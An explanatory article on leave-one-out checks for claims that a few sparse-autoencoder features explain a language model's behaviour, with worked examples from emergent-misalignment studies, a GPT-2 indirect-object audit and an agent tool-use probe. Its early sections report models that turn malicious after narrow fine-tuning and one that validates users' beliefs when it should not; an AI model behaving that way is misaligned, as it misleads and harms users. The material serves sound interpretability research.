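# Leave-one-out checks on claims that a few internal features explain a model's behaviour

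## What it means for a feature to depend on one prompt

Researchers often explain a language model's behaviour by naming a few internal features. They run the model on a set of prompts, score a very large number of features by how closely each one is associated with the behaviour, and keep the few with the highest scores. The score is usually an average over the prompts, so it can be high because the feature matters a little on nearly every prompt or because it matters enormously on one. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can do a leave-one-out check, which means removing one prompt, recomputing the score, putting the prompt back, and repeating this for every prompt. If the score drops sharply when one particular prompt is removed, it depended mostly on that prompt and is much weaker evidence for a general claim about the model than it first appeared.

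### Activations, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next word. Each position in the list is roughly a neuron, and early work tried to explain models neuron by neuron. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this worked poorly because a single neuron could be active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and most neurons belong to many mixtures.

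A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to take these mixtures apart. Its encoder turns the activations for one token into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here x is the activation list for one token, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that direction in this token, never below zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the f's. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each token with few directions, in the hope that each direction will match something a person can recognise. Shu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. A feature is one direction with its strength, which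 OpenAI's researchers call a "latent".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The autoencoder that OpenAI built for its model GPT-4o has 2.1 million features and allows 64 of them per token, about 0.003 percent. A feature that is inactive on most text may well be active on only one prompt in a small set, so it is not unusual for it to score zero on all the others.

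### Three links between a feature and a behaviour

A feature can explain a model's behaviour only once someone has linked it to something the model does. The easiest way is to show that the feature is more active when the behaviour occurs than when it does not. In ablation, the researcher sets the feature to zero, or to its average over ordinary text, and measures how the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and again looks at the output.

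Activity, ablation and steering provide different kinds of evidence about a feature. For a feature they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active and, separately, that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. Activity alone shows only a correlation. Ablation and steering are both interventions, but ablation measures what a feature contributed to an output the model actually gave, while steering measures what the feature could cause if its activation were increased.

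In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI selected features first by activity and then by steering. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained further on bad material in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team used 44 test prompts, ranging from a request for hangover help to a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They measured each feature's average activity on these prompts before and after the extra training, and ranked the features by the increase, averaged over nine misaligned models. They then steered with the 1,000 features that had increased most, at one fixed strength. For the 40 strongest, they tuned the steering strength while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent, and ended with ten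 features out of 2.1 million. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion post from December 2025, examines the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Turning some of them back up returned the misaligned models to good behaviour, but turning many of the same features down in the original model had only a limited ability to make it misbehave. Activity and causal influence can therefore diverge widely, and even a steering result applies only to the direction of steering and the starting model tested.

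All three kinds of evidence give one number per prompt, which researchers then average, so a leave-one-out check applies to any of them.

### OpenAI's attribution study

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, try to fix the first step of that procedure, which ranks features by how much their activity changes. The features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so the ranking can miss those that matter most. It also requires two closely related models, one with the problem and one without. The method they propose instead compares a single model's good and bad answers to the same prompt.

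Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried it on two models. The first had become broadly misaligned as a result of learning to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from this model, using prompts that it sometimes answered well and sometimes badly. Each pair had one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs from it.

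For each pair they wanted to know what ablation would do. Suppose one replaces the amount of a feature's direction in the activations with its average over a large range of text. If the completion then becomes less probable, the feature was helping to produce it. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which is too expensive for an autoencoder with two million of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimated it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the true curve by a straight line:

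δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, a is the activation list at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss on the completion changes as the activations change. (A lower loss means a more probable completion.) The attribution δ is large when the direction is strongly present and pushing along it would make the completion more probable. A feature that could produce the behaviour but is no more present than usual has zero attribution. The estimate is decent only where the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual value and the average. The authors note this limit.

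They averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt, subtracted the value for the good completion from the value for the bad one, and averaged that difference over the pairs. The 100 features with the largest average difference became the candidates. As a separate test, they steered each candidate down in the misaligned model and up in an aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both case studies, more of these 100 features could change the behaviour than of the 100 they had chosen by activity, and the average change was larger.

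One feature, which the authors call "provocative", came first in both rankings. Steering with it also had the largest effect in both, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The words most closely aligned with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

A single prompt could determine whether a feature makes the list of 100 candidates in either case study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that averaging over prompts reduces the noise from the choice of prompts, and each pair has only 1/35 of the weight in the first case study and 1/148 in the second. But attribution is a product of two quantities with no fixed ceiling, so in the first case study a pair with a value 34 times the typical one counts for as much as the other 34 pairs together. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report no check in which they removed prompts and recomputed the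 ranking, so it is unknown how many of the candidates in either list are there because of a single pair. They also give the number of pairs but not the number of distinct prompts, and if several pairs came from one prompt, the effective sample is smaller than 35 or 148.

The provocative feature probably does not depend on one prompt. It ranked first on two sets of pairs that display different behaviours, so a fluke would have had to happen twice. Its steering effect is also too large to come from one prompt on any test of reasonable size, because a misalignment rate, unlike an attribution, cannot exceed 100 percent. On 44 equally weighted prompts like those of Wang and colleagues, a single prompt can move the average by at most 2.3 percentage points, so a rise of 53 points would need a contribution from at least 24 of them. A candidate's steering effect of only two or three points could come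 from just one or two prompts. For every candidate, the claim that it helped cause the bad completions the model gave without steering still depends on the average attribution.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the activity of each top feature on a single prompt could sort their models into aligned and misaligned. For the features that steer misalignment best, the sorting was accurate on any single prompt from the evaluation set. This is a stronger result than a leave-one-out check would give, since that check can only show that no single prompt is necessary. However, the result supports a claim about the features' activity, not about their effects under steering.

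### The leave-one-out check

Suppose there are n items, where an item is the unit the researcher leaves out, in the simplest case a prompt. A candidate feature is one that has passed the first selection but is not yet accepted as an explanation. Let x_i be its effect on item i, which may be a difference in activity or the result of ablation or steering, and let m be the average of the n effects. A supporting item is one on which the feature shows the claimed effect.

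All the effects together add up to n·m. Taking away item i leaves n·m − x_i, spread over the n − 1 items that remain, so the mean without item i is

(n·m − x_i) / (n − 1)

The researcher removes each item in turn, recomputes the feature's mean effect without it, and looks at the lowest of these leave-one-out means. Suppose the researcher reports a feature if its mean effect reaches some cut-off. A candidate is a robust feature if its lowest leave-one-out mean still reaches the cut-off. It is a single-item feature if it passes on the full set but fails when one particular item is removed.

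In an example with eight prompts and a cut-off of 0.05, feature A has an effect of 0.80 on one prompt and no effect on the other seven. Feature B has effects of 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.12. Both features have a mean effect of 0.10, twice the cut-off, so ranking them by mean effect would give them the same rank.

Removing feature A's one strong prompt lowers its mean to (0.80 − 0.80)/7 = 0, so A is a single-item feature. Removing feature B's strongest prompt leaves a mean of (0.80 − 0.12)/7, about 0.097, so B is robust. The comparison uses the lowest recomputed mean because the other means, or an average of all eight, would hide A's dependence on one prompt. Removing any of A's seven other prompts *raises* its mean to about 0.114, so A passes in seven of the eight recomputations, and the average of all eight is still exactly 0.10.

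For a plain mean, removing the largest effect always gives the lowest value, so that is the only removal to check for each feature. The largest effect a robust feature can have is c + n(m − c), where c is the cut-off, n is the number of prompts and m is the mean across all of them. With a mean of 0.10 and a cut-off of 0.05, this limit is 0.45 for eight prompts, 1.80 for 35 and 7.45 for 148, the last being nearly 75 times the mean. In a larger set, a single prompt's effect has to be far more extreme before a feature depends on it, which is one reason to worry more about a claim from eight prompts than about one from 148.

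### Counting, rescoring and selecting again

A feature can have several supporting items and still fail the leave-one-out check, or have few and pass it, so counting supporting items is not a reliable substitute for the check. The table shows this with three more invented features, counting any effect above zero as support.

| Feature | Effects on the eight prompts | Mean | Supporting items | Lowest leave-one-out mean | Result at a cut-off of 0.05 |
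|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 0.80, seven of 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | single-item |
| B | eight from 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.097 | robust |
| C | two of 0.40, six of 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.057 | robust |
| D | one of 0.66, seven of 0.02 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.02 | single-item |
| E | one of 0.065, seven of 0.049 | 0.051 | 8 | 0.049 | single-item |

Feature D has some effect on every prompt, so it would be accurate to report that it "worked on eight out of eight", but nearly all of its mean effect comes from one prompt. Feature C's effect comes entirely from two prompts, and it passes the check because the check never removes both at once.

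Feature E's effects are almost as even as those of B. It fails the check only because its mean is just above the cut-off, and removing its best prompt brings the mean below it. E therefore meets the definition of "single-item", but the label is misleading. A feature can fail because its evidence is concentrated or because its mean was barely above the cut-off, and the size of the drop shows which. A's mean falls from 0.10 to 0, while E's falls from 0.051 to 0.049.

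The checks so far rescore a candidate that the researcher has already chosen. Repeating the whole selection takes more work, but it shows which features would have been chosen without a given prompt. The researcher removes the prompt and ranks all two million features again. A feature that narrowly missed the list may now enter it, and a candidate that passed the rescoring may lose its place to a feature whose score rose more. When the rule is a rank, such as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's top 100, the cut-off is the score of the hundredth feature, which also changes when a prompt is removed. A researcher who only rescores has to hold that cut-off fixed. Wang and colleagues repeated their ranking by activity on entirely different text, the material used for the extra training, and two of their ten steering features no longer ranked in the top thousand.

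Leaving out a prompt is also easy to confuse with leaving out a feature, since papers describe both as removing something to see what changes. The difference is easier to see in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, where each cell holds the effect of that feature on that prompt. The leave-one-out check deletes a row and recomputes the result from the remaining rows. It leaves the model, the feature and the other prompts unchanged, and it requires no further model runs if the researcher has kept the individual cells. Ablation acts on a column. The researcher keeps the prompts the same, changes the model's activations, and either runs the model again or uses an approximation such as attribution instead. Ablation can establish that the output depends on the feature, but the researcher has to compare the rows to see whether that dependence appears on many prompts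 or only one.

### Origins in statistics

Recomputing a result without each observation in turn is a much older practice than language modelling. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, credits the jackknife method to Maurice Quenouille, in publications of 1949 and 1956, and its popularity to John Tukey, in 1958. According to *The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016), Quenouille wanted to correct the bias of an estimate, and Tukey used the same recomputed values for confidence limits. The jackknife turns the spread of the n leave-one-out values into a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For a simple mean, the result equals the ordinary standard error, which is about 0.005 for feature B and 0.10 for feature A. Feature A's standard error is as large as its mean, which is true of any feature with only one nonzero effect, whatever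 the size of that effect.

A researcher who printed standard errors beside the means would therefore have had a warning about feature A, but standard errors are not a dependable substitute for the check. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found that removing less than 1 percent of the sample could overturn results of several economics papers, and that standard errors do not reflect this kind of sensitivity. Their work belongs to a second tradition, the search for influential observations, which are the data points a conclusion depends on. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, cites the book *Regression Diagnostics* and R. Dennis Cook's work on detecting such observations in linear regression. The check for features uses the jackknife's method of recomputation for the same purpose as these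 diagnostics.

The newer methods also consider removing more than one observation. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), a study of gene activity, measures robustness by the smallest share of observations whose removal would flip the sign of a result or erase its significance. Testing every small subset quickly becomes infeasible, so Broderick and colleagues offer an approximation. The problem is much easier for the mean effect of one feature, because the most damaging subset of any size is the items with the largest effects. Removing the top two would have shown that feature C's mean effect depended on them.

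Genetics also has a close precedent for using the check to decide what to report. A typical experiment yields a list of genes, and software then looks for biological categories with more members on the list than chance would produce. A single gene can make a category look significant. *The Jackknife Estimation Method* describes a program called EASE that addresses this by recomputing the significance test with one gene left out. In its example of a 206-gene list, a category whose only known member was on the list had a p-value of 0.0152 (the probability of getting at least that many members on the list by chance). A category with 20 of its 787 known members on the list was only slightly less significant. The EASE score moved the one-gene category to 1, the worst possible value, and left the other below 0.0274. *Glucocorticoid Receptor-Dependent Gene Regulatory Networks*, a study that used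 the program, defines the score as the upper bound of the recomputed probabilities. Using the upper bound is the same pessimistic choice as taking the lowest leave-one-out mean, because a high probability counts against a category.

*The Jackknife Estimation Method* warns that the jackknife suits only independent observations and gives useless results on correlated ones. Prompts are often correlated, because researchers tend to write them in families, from one template or around one topic. If all eight prompts contain the same word and a feature responds to that word, removing any one prompt leaves seven that contain it, and the feature passes with effects as even as those of B.

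## A feature that predicted failure only on prompts about keys

In a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, the auditors looked for features that separate the prompts on which the model fails from those on which it succeeds. Their strongest feature responded to the word "keys", which appeared in 45 of their 300 prompts. When they removed all 45 together and reran the comparison, most of the features that had been significant were no longer significant, partly because the word was gone and partly because far fewer failures were left to study.

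### The task and the measurements

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The audit used a task called indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had used to try to explain one of the model's behaviours from end to end. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the recipient. The sentences come from templates with slots for names, a place and an object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them from lists of common words. They attributed most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another.

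The auditors generated 300 such prompts with eight different objects, and the model gave the right name on 239 of them, or 79.7 percent. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported 99.3 percent, but they used an easier standard, counting how often the model assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one. The audit required the right name to be the most probable of all possible next words, so a continuation such as "the" or "her" counted as a failure.

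For each prompt, the auditors passed the activations from layer 8 through a 24,576-feature sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom released in 2024. They averaged each feature's strength over the last three tokens of the prompt. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to". The average therefore includes the object's position but not the positions of the names, which favours features that respond to objects.

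They then compared each feature's strength on the 61 failures with its strength on the 239 successes, using Cohen's d:

d = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of values within the two groups. A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart, and a negative d means the feature is stronger on successes. By convention, a d beyond 0.8 in either direction is a large effect.

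Cohen's d measures the size of a difference but does not show whether chance could have produced it. The auditors therefore needed a significance test, with a correction for testing 24,576 features. Without a correction, about 1,200 features would pass at the usual 5 percent level even if none were related to failure. The auditors used Holm's correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/24,576 (about two in a million), the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. On the full set, 146 features passed and 105 had an effect beyond 0.8.

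### Feature 17,491

Feature 17,491 had the largest effect, with a d of 2.93. Its average strength was 56 times higher on failures than on successes. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of features, labels it "cryptographic keys". The feature barely activates unless the object in the sentence is "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3 percent) and on 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects (7.5 percent).

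The statistics for feature 17,491 are almost exactly what any detector of the word "keys" would produce. Consider an imaginary feature with a strength of 1 on every keys prompt and 0 on every other prompt. It would be active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, so its d would be 2.91 and its average would be 55 times higher on failures. The auditors also measured how well feature 17,491 alone could predict failure, using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success (with ties counting as half). The AUC was 0.839 for feature 17,491 and would be 0.838 for the imaginary feature. These three statistics therefore show very little about feature 17,491 beyond the fact that it responds to "keys", and they are weak evidence that the model takes household keys for cryptographic ones and loses track of who is giving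 what to whom.

To test causation, the auditors subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations at every token on the 45 keys prompts. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7 percent to 4.4 percent, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change. The auditors concluded that the feature is a correlate of failure and "not a sufficient cause at this layer".

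"Not a necessary cause" would be more accurate, because the ablation shows that the failures still happen without the feature. Testing whether the feature is sufficient would require steering with it, for example by adding its direction on prompts about drinks and counting new failures. The auditors also say that their ablation doesn't rule out that the damage happens before layer 8, or that several features share the causal role, so that removing one makes no difference.

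The paper's prediction results fit the idea that many of the top features carry the same information. A classifier using only the strongest feature had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.838 for the top five features and 0.837 for the top ten, as one would expect if all ten mainly respond to whether the prompt contains "keys". The AUC rose to 0.872 with 20 features and 0.927 with 100. The raw activations, without any autoencoder, gave 0.929.

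A feature can get onto the list even if it responds to more than the word "keys". Suppose a feature is connected with failure only because its average strength shifts on keys prompts. Those prompts make up 69 percent of the failures and about 1 percent of the successes, so most of the shift appears as a difference between failures and successes. A shift of about 1.1 standard deviations produces a d above 0.7, which is roughly where significance begins in this audit. Features for plural nouns, locks or household objects could qualify this way.

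### Removing one prompt at a time

A leave-one-out check that removed one prompt at a time would have classified feature 17,491 as robust. For the imaginary detector, removing one of the 42 failed keys prompts lowers d the most, but only from 2.91 to 2.89, because the other 41 still supply the same evidence. A researcher would have to remove about 25 of the 42 together before the detector stopped being significant.

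Generating new prompts would not have revealed the problem either. The auditors repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, each of which produced a different set of 300 prompts from the same templates and word lists. The failure rate on keys prompts stayed between 75.0 and 93.3 percent, so the model does have difficulty with the word. But feature 17,491 came first in only one of the five runs. Feature 7,536 came first in two, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each.

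The auditors took this to mean that the behaviour is stable but the choice of headline feature depends on the seed. One plausible explanation is that several features respond about equally well to the word "keys", and a handful of prompts determines which of them ranks highest. Changing the seed can reveal this instability but not the features' dependence on "keys", because every new set contains keys prompts.

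The item to leave out therefore had to be the object. Grouping by object gives the audit eight items instead of 300, so a leave-one-out check takes eight reruns, each without one object. In the rerun without "keys", the imaginary detector goes from a d of 2.91 to no activity.

### Which word is the item?

The object was the right item to leave out in this audit, but the same templates have other slots, and a different word can matter for a different claim. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly nine million sentences that one family of the original templates can produce. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348 percent of them. To locate these errors, ronakrm compared the average result with and without each name in each role. This is a leave-one-out comparison with a name as the item, applied to the model's behaviour instead of its features.

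"Lisa" stood out as the name of the giver, and the worst Lisa sentences were those with "Katie" as the recipient. In these, the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one by only 0.02 on average, compared with 1.82 for the other recipients. Since the standard deviation was 1.19, the wrong name must score higher in roughly half of the Lisa and Katie sentences. The natural item to leave out here is a pair of words. A researcher who left out one object at a time would have missed this failure, because Lisa and Katie appear with every object.

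Earlier work had also found evidence that the objects are not interchangeable. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested whether the attention heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified reproduce the full model's behaviour. They replaced the contributions from outside this circuit with those from a run on a second, randomly chosen sentence, and measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's across a million pairs of sentences. The average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. They report that the circuit fails most strongly when the object is a "kiss" or a "necklace", and they suggest that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts.

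Whether romance stands out in their list of the ten worst pairs depends on whether we count pairs or distinct sentences. Six of the ten pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but all four kiss pairs use the same sentence, about Erica and Justin, with four different replacement sentences. Counting each sentence once leaves one about a kiss, two about necklaces and three about basketballs. Romance is then no more common than basketball in the list, although uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso offer further evidence for the romantic pattern in an appendix.

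All ten pairs also have someone with a typically male name giving something to someone with a typically female name, while all the names in the replacement sentence are typically male. The change of gender may be what disrupts the circuit, at least in part. Separating the two explanations would require leaving out objects in one analysis and combinations of names in another.

For prompts made from templates, it is sensible to calculate the failure rate for every word in every slot before looking at any features. In the audit, this would have shown a failure rate of 93.3 percent for one object and an average of 7.5 percent for the other seven. Freely written prompts have no slots, so finding the right groups takes more work. General methods for finding them appear later, in the discussion of removing groups of prompts.

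However well the items are chosen, a leave-one-out check can only use words that are in the dataset. The eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used were ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. Testing GPT-2 small on any of these would not have revealed its trouble with keys.

### The rerun without keys

The auditors ran their comparison again on the 255 prompts with other objects. Holm's correction now left 5 significant features instead of 146.

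| | All 300 prompts | 255 prompts without keys |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 61 | 19 |
| Successes | 239 | 236 |
| Significant features | 146 | 5 |
| Features with an effect beyond 0.8 | 105 | 31 |
| Largest effect | 2.93 | about 1.40 |

They concluded that the remaining differences between failures and successes are real but small, and that "keys" looks like an outlier. They withdrew the suggestion that interference from individual features broadly explains the model's failures on this task, and wrote that readers might have believed it if only the first result had been published.

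The rerun justifies dropping feature 17,491 as a general explanation of failure. It does not show that the feature is useless or that its link with "keys" is spurious, and some features that respond to a single word have causal effects. The audit's data also cannot show whether the feature predicts failure among the keys prompts, because the model succeeded on only three of them. Testing this would require a larger set of keys prompts with enough successes for comparison.

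The rerun is harder to interpret for the other features, because the removal also took away 42 of the 61 failures. With fewer failures, a feature needs a larger effect to pass the same test. The fall from 146 to 5 could mean that nearly all of the features had been tracking one word, but some of it could also be due to the smaller number of failures. The auditors note that the smaller set provides weaker statistical evidence, but they do not estimate how much of the fall this explains.

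### How much of the fall is lost power?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. In the ordinary t-test, which assumes that both groups have the same spread, the test statistic is related to d by

t = d × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

where n₁ is the number of failures and n₂ the number of successes. The square root is about 6.97 for the full set and 4.19 for the reduced one. Almost all of this change comes from the failures, since only three successes disappeared. To pass the corrected threshold, t has to be about 4.85 in both sets. Dividing by the square root gives the smallest d that counts as significant, which rises from about 0.7 to about 1.16. A feature with a d of 0.9 on both sets of prompts would therefore be significant in the first analysis and not in the second.

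The auditors cite Welch's version of the t-test, which does not assume equal spread. Its statistic is

t = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances within the two groups. Nearly all the uncertainty now comes from the smaller group, and 19 values give only a rough estimate of their own variance. Welch's test allows for this by demanding a larger t. If the two groups have the same spread, the required value is about 5.1 with 61 failures and about 6.5 with 19. The smallest significant d then rises from 0.73 to 1.55, so the loss of power is worse than the simpler formula suggests.

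Under Welch's test, the limit also depends on how much the feature varies within each group. The table below gives the smallest significant d under several assumptions, with the correction applied to all 24,576 features.

| Test and assumption | 61 failures, 239 successes | 19 failures, 236 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Welch, equal variances | 0.73 | 1.55 |
| Welch, variance on failures half as large | 0.58 | 1.11 |
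| Welch, variance on failures twice as large | 0.90 | 2.13 |

No single row can be right for every feature. The five surviving features had effects of at most about 1.40, below the limit of 1.55 for equal variances. Perhaps they varied less on failures than on successes, or the correction covered fewer than 24,576 features, since a feature that is inactive on every prompt cannot be tested. Fewer tests would lower the limits in both columns, but the limit would still be much higher with 19 failures than with 61.

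Feature 10,036 is stronger on successes, with a d of −1.01 on the full set, and its label concerns granting or offering something to others. The auditors found it encouraging that a feature for giving is more active when the model correctly completes a sentence about giving. The feature did not survive the correction on the reduced set. But the limits there are higher, and even an unchanged effect of 1.01 would have missed every limit in the right-hand column, so its disappearance is no evidence that it depended on the keys prompts.

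Removing the keys prompts reduces the test's power. Suppose a feature has a true d of 1 with or without those prompts, and equal variance in the two groups. Under Welch's test, it would be significant about 96 percent of the time with 61 failures, but only about 6 percent of the time with 19. If all 146 features were like this one, only about nine would still be significant after the removal, even though none of them had anything to do with "keys". The fall from 146 to 5 therefore cannot show by itself that the features depended on the word.

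The effect sizes are better evidence that many of them did. The number of features with a d beyond 0.8 fell from 105 to 31. Lost power cannot explain a fall this large, because the 0.8 threshold does not depend on the number of failures. If the true effects had not changed, the second count should have been somewhere near the first.

The 31 probably include some features by chance. With 19 failures, estimates of d are noisier, with a standard error of about 0.24 instead of 0.14. A feature with no true effect has about a one in 1,100 chance of showing a d beyond 0.8. If all 24,576 features varied across the prompts, more than 20 would pass that threshold by chance. The real number should be much lower, because most features are probably inactive on such similar sentences. On the full set, almost none would pass it by chance. So the count of significant features exaggerates how much disappeared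 with the keys prompts, and the count of large effects probably understates it.

### What to report beside the number of survivors

A count of surviving features is hard to interpret without the number of failures left after the removal. Readers told that five of 146 features survived also need to know that the second analysis had only 19 failures, or they may take the result as a finding about the features alone. Reporting the number of prompts is not enough, because the test is limited by the number of failures, and the audit kept 85 percent of its prompts but only 31 percent of its failures.

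Each candidate feature's effect size should also be reported before and after the removal, with an interval around each value. The totals, 105 and 31, do not show whether the 31 were among the original 105 or are different features that passed the threshold because of noise, but paired values would. They would also distinguish a feature that went from 1.0 to 0.1 from one that went from 1.0 to 0.9, even though a significance test with 19 failures would probably reject both features. The intervals matter because an estimate of 0.9 from 19 failures is compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 1.4.

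A researcher could measure the loss of power directly by removing 42 failures and 3 successes at random from the prompts about all objects, the same numbers that dropping "keys" removes, then counting the significant features and repeating this many times. If about five features usually remain significant after the random removals too, the fall from 146 is not evidence of anything specific to "keys". If 40 usually remain, most of the difference between 40 and 5 is due to the word. The auditors have released the strength of every feature on every prompt, so anyone could do this without running the model again.

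A feature that is silent on all the remaining prompts has no effect size to report. Its average is zero in both groups and it has no spread, so its d is zero divided by zero. It belongs in a separate category, "silent without the removed prompts", because listing it as not significant would suggest that the researcher had tested it on the other prompts and found no difference.

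## Small samples in which one decision or one feature carries the result

Removing a single prompt made almost no difference to the keys audit, which had 300 prompts, but in a test with ten items, one item can account for the whole result. In a May 2026 study of AI agents, one item accounts for nearly all of the result for one of the two models. The study also shows how much a reader can work out from a published average.

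### A probe for tool use

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call tools, such as a calculator or a database search. Agents sometimes answer from memory when they should have called a tool. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to detect this error from the model's activations just before each step. They studied two openly available models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

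Their detector is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a model's activations. Here the fact is whether the next step requires a tool. The labels came from an NVIDIA dataset of recorded agent tasks, in which a step requires a tool if the correct next action is a tool call. For each step, Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action and passed the result through sparse autoencoders at several layers. They kept the features that best separated the two kinds of step, 200 for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma. The probe combines them as

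p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

where each z is the strength of a feature, each w is a weight learned in training, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A p above 0.5 is a prediction that the step needs a tool.

To find out which features the probe relies on, Tatsat and Shater set some of the highest-ranked ones to zero and recalculated p. This removes each feature's w·z from the sum and changes nothing else. The language model does not run again, so the test shows the effect on the probe's output, not on the agent's action. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave interventions on the model's own tool calls to future work.

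The probe's output and the agent's action often differ. When Tatsat and Shater replayed tasks held out of the training data, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2 percent of the steps that required one. The probe predicted a tool call on about three quarters of those failures. This makes it useful for flagging missed calls, but it also shows that a feature can matter to the probe without having much influence on what the agent does. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of agents that call tools unnecessarily, ranked features by whether the model actually called a tool, then intervened along those features' directions to counteract the model's bias towards calling.

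### Ten steps per model

Tatsat and Shater ran their ablation on ten held-out steps for each model.

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the probe | 200 | 2,000 |
| Features ablated together | 10 | 200 |
| Predictions reversed | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Reversals left after removing one reversed step | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mean change in p | 0.431 | 0.146 |
| Lowest possible mean after removing one step | 0.37 | 0.05 |

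Tatsat and Shater ablated the features together, so the candidate is the whole set, and the check leaves out one step at a time. If the criterion is that ablation reverses at least one prediction, the GPT-OSS result holds whichever step is left out, but the Gemma result depends on a single step.

Tatsat and Shater attribute Gemma's weaker response to the larger number of features in its probe. They may be right, but ten steps are too few to establish that the reversal rates differ. If both probes were equally likely to reverse, a gap at least as large as four against one would occur about 30 percent of the time.

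Reversals are also a crude measure of ablation's effect. A fall in p from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as a reversal, but a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. Borderline steps are common. Tatsat and Shater print every value of p for two financial conversations with GPT-OSS, and 8 of the 32 values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Gemma's one reversal could therefore reflect a large effect or a slight change to a borderline prediction. The mean change in p is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is.

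As a control, Tatsat and Shater ablated random features. They call the effect negligible but give no figures. The control is meant to rule out the possibility that ablating any features would change the probe's output, and how well it does this depends on which features they sampled from. A feature outside the 200 has no weight in the GPT-OSS probe, and a feature that is inactive on a step adds nothing to the sum there, so ablating either kind leaves p unchanged. A stricter control would sample only from features that have weight in the probe and are active on the step.

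### What a published mean can rule out

A reader who has only the mean can still limit how much one step could matter, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. If the mean change over n steps is m, putting 1 for the removed effect in the leave-one-out formula shows that the mean over the remaining steps is at least

(n·m − 1) / (n − 1)

For GPT-OSS this gives (4.31 − 1)/9, or about 0.37. For Gemma it gives (1.46 − 1)/9, or about 0.05.

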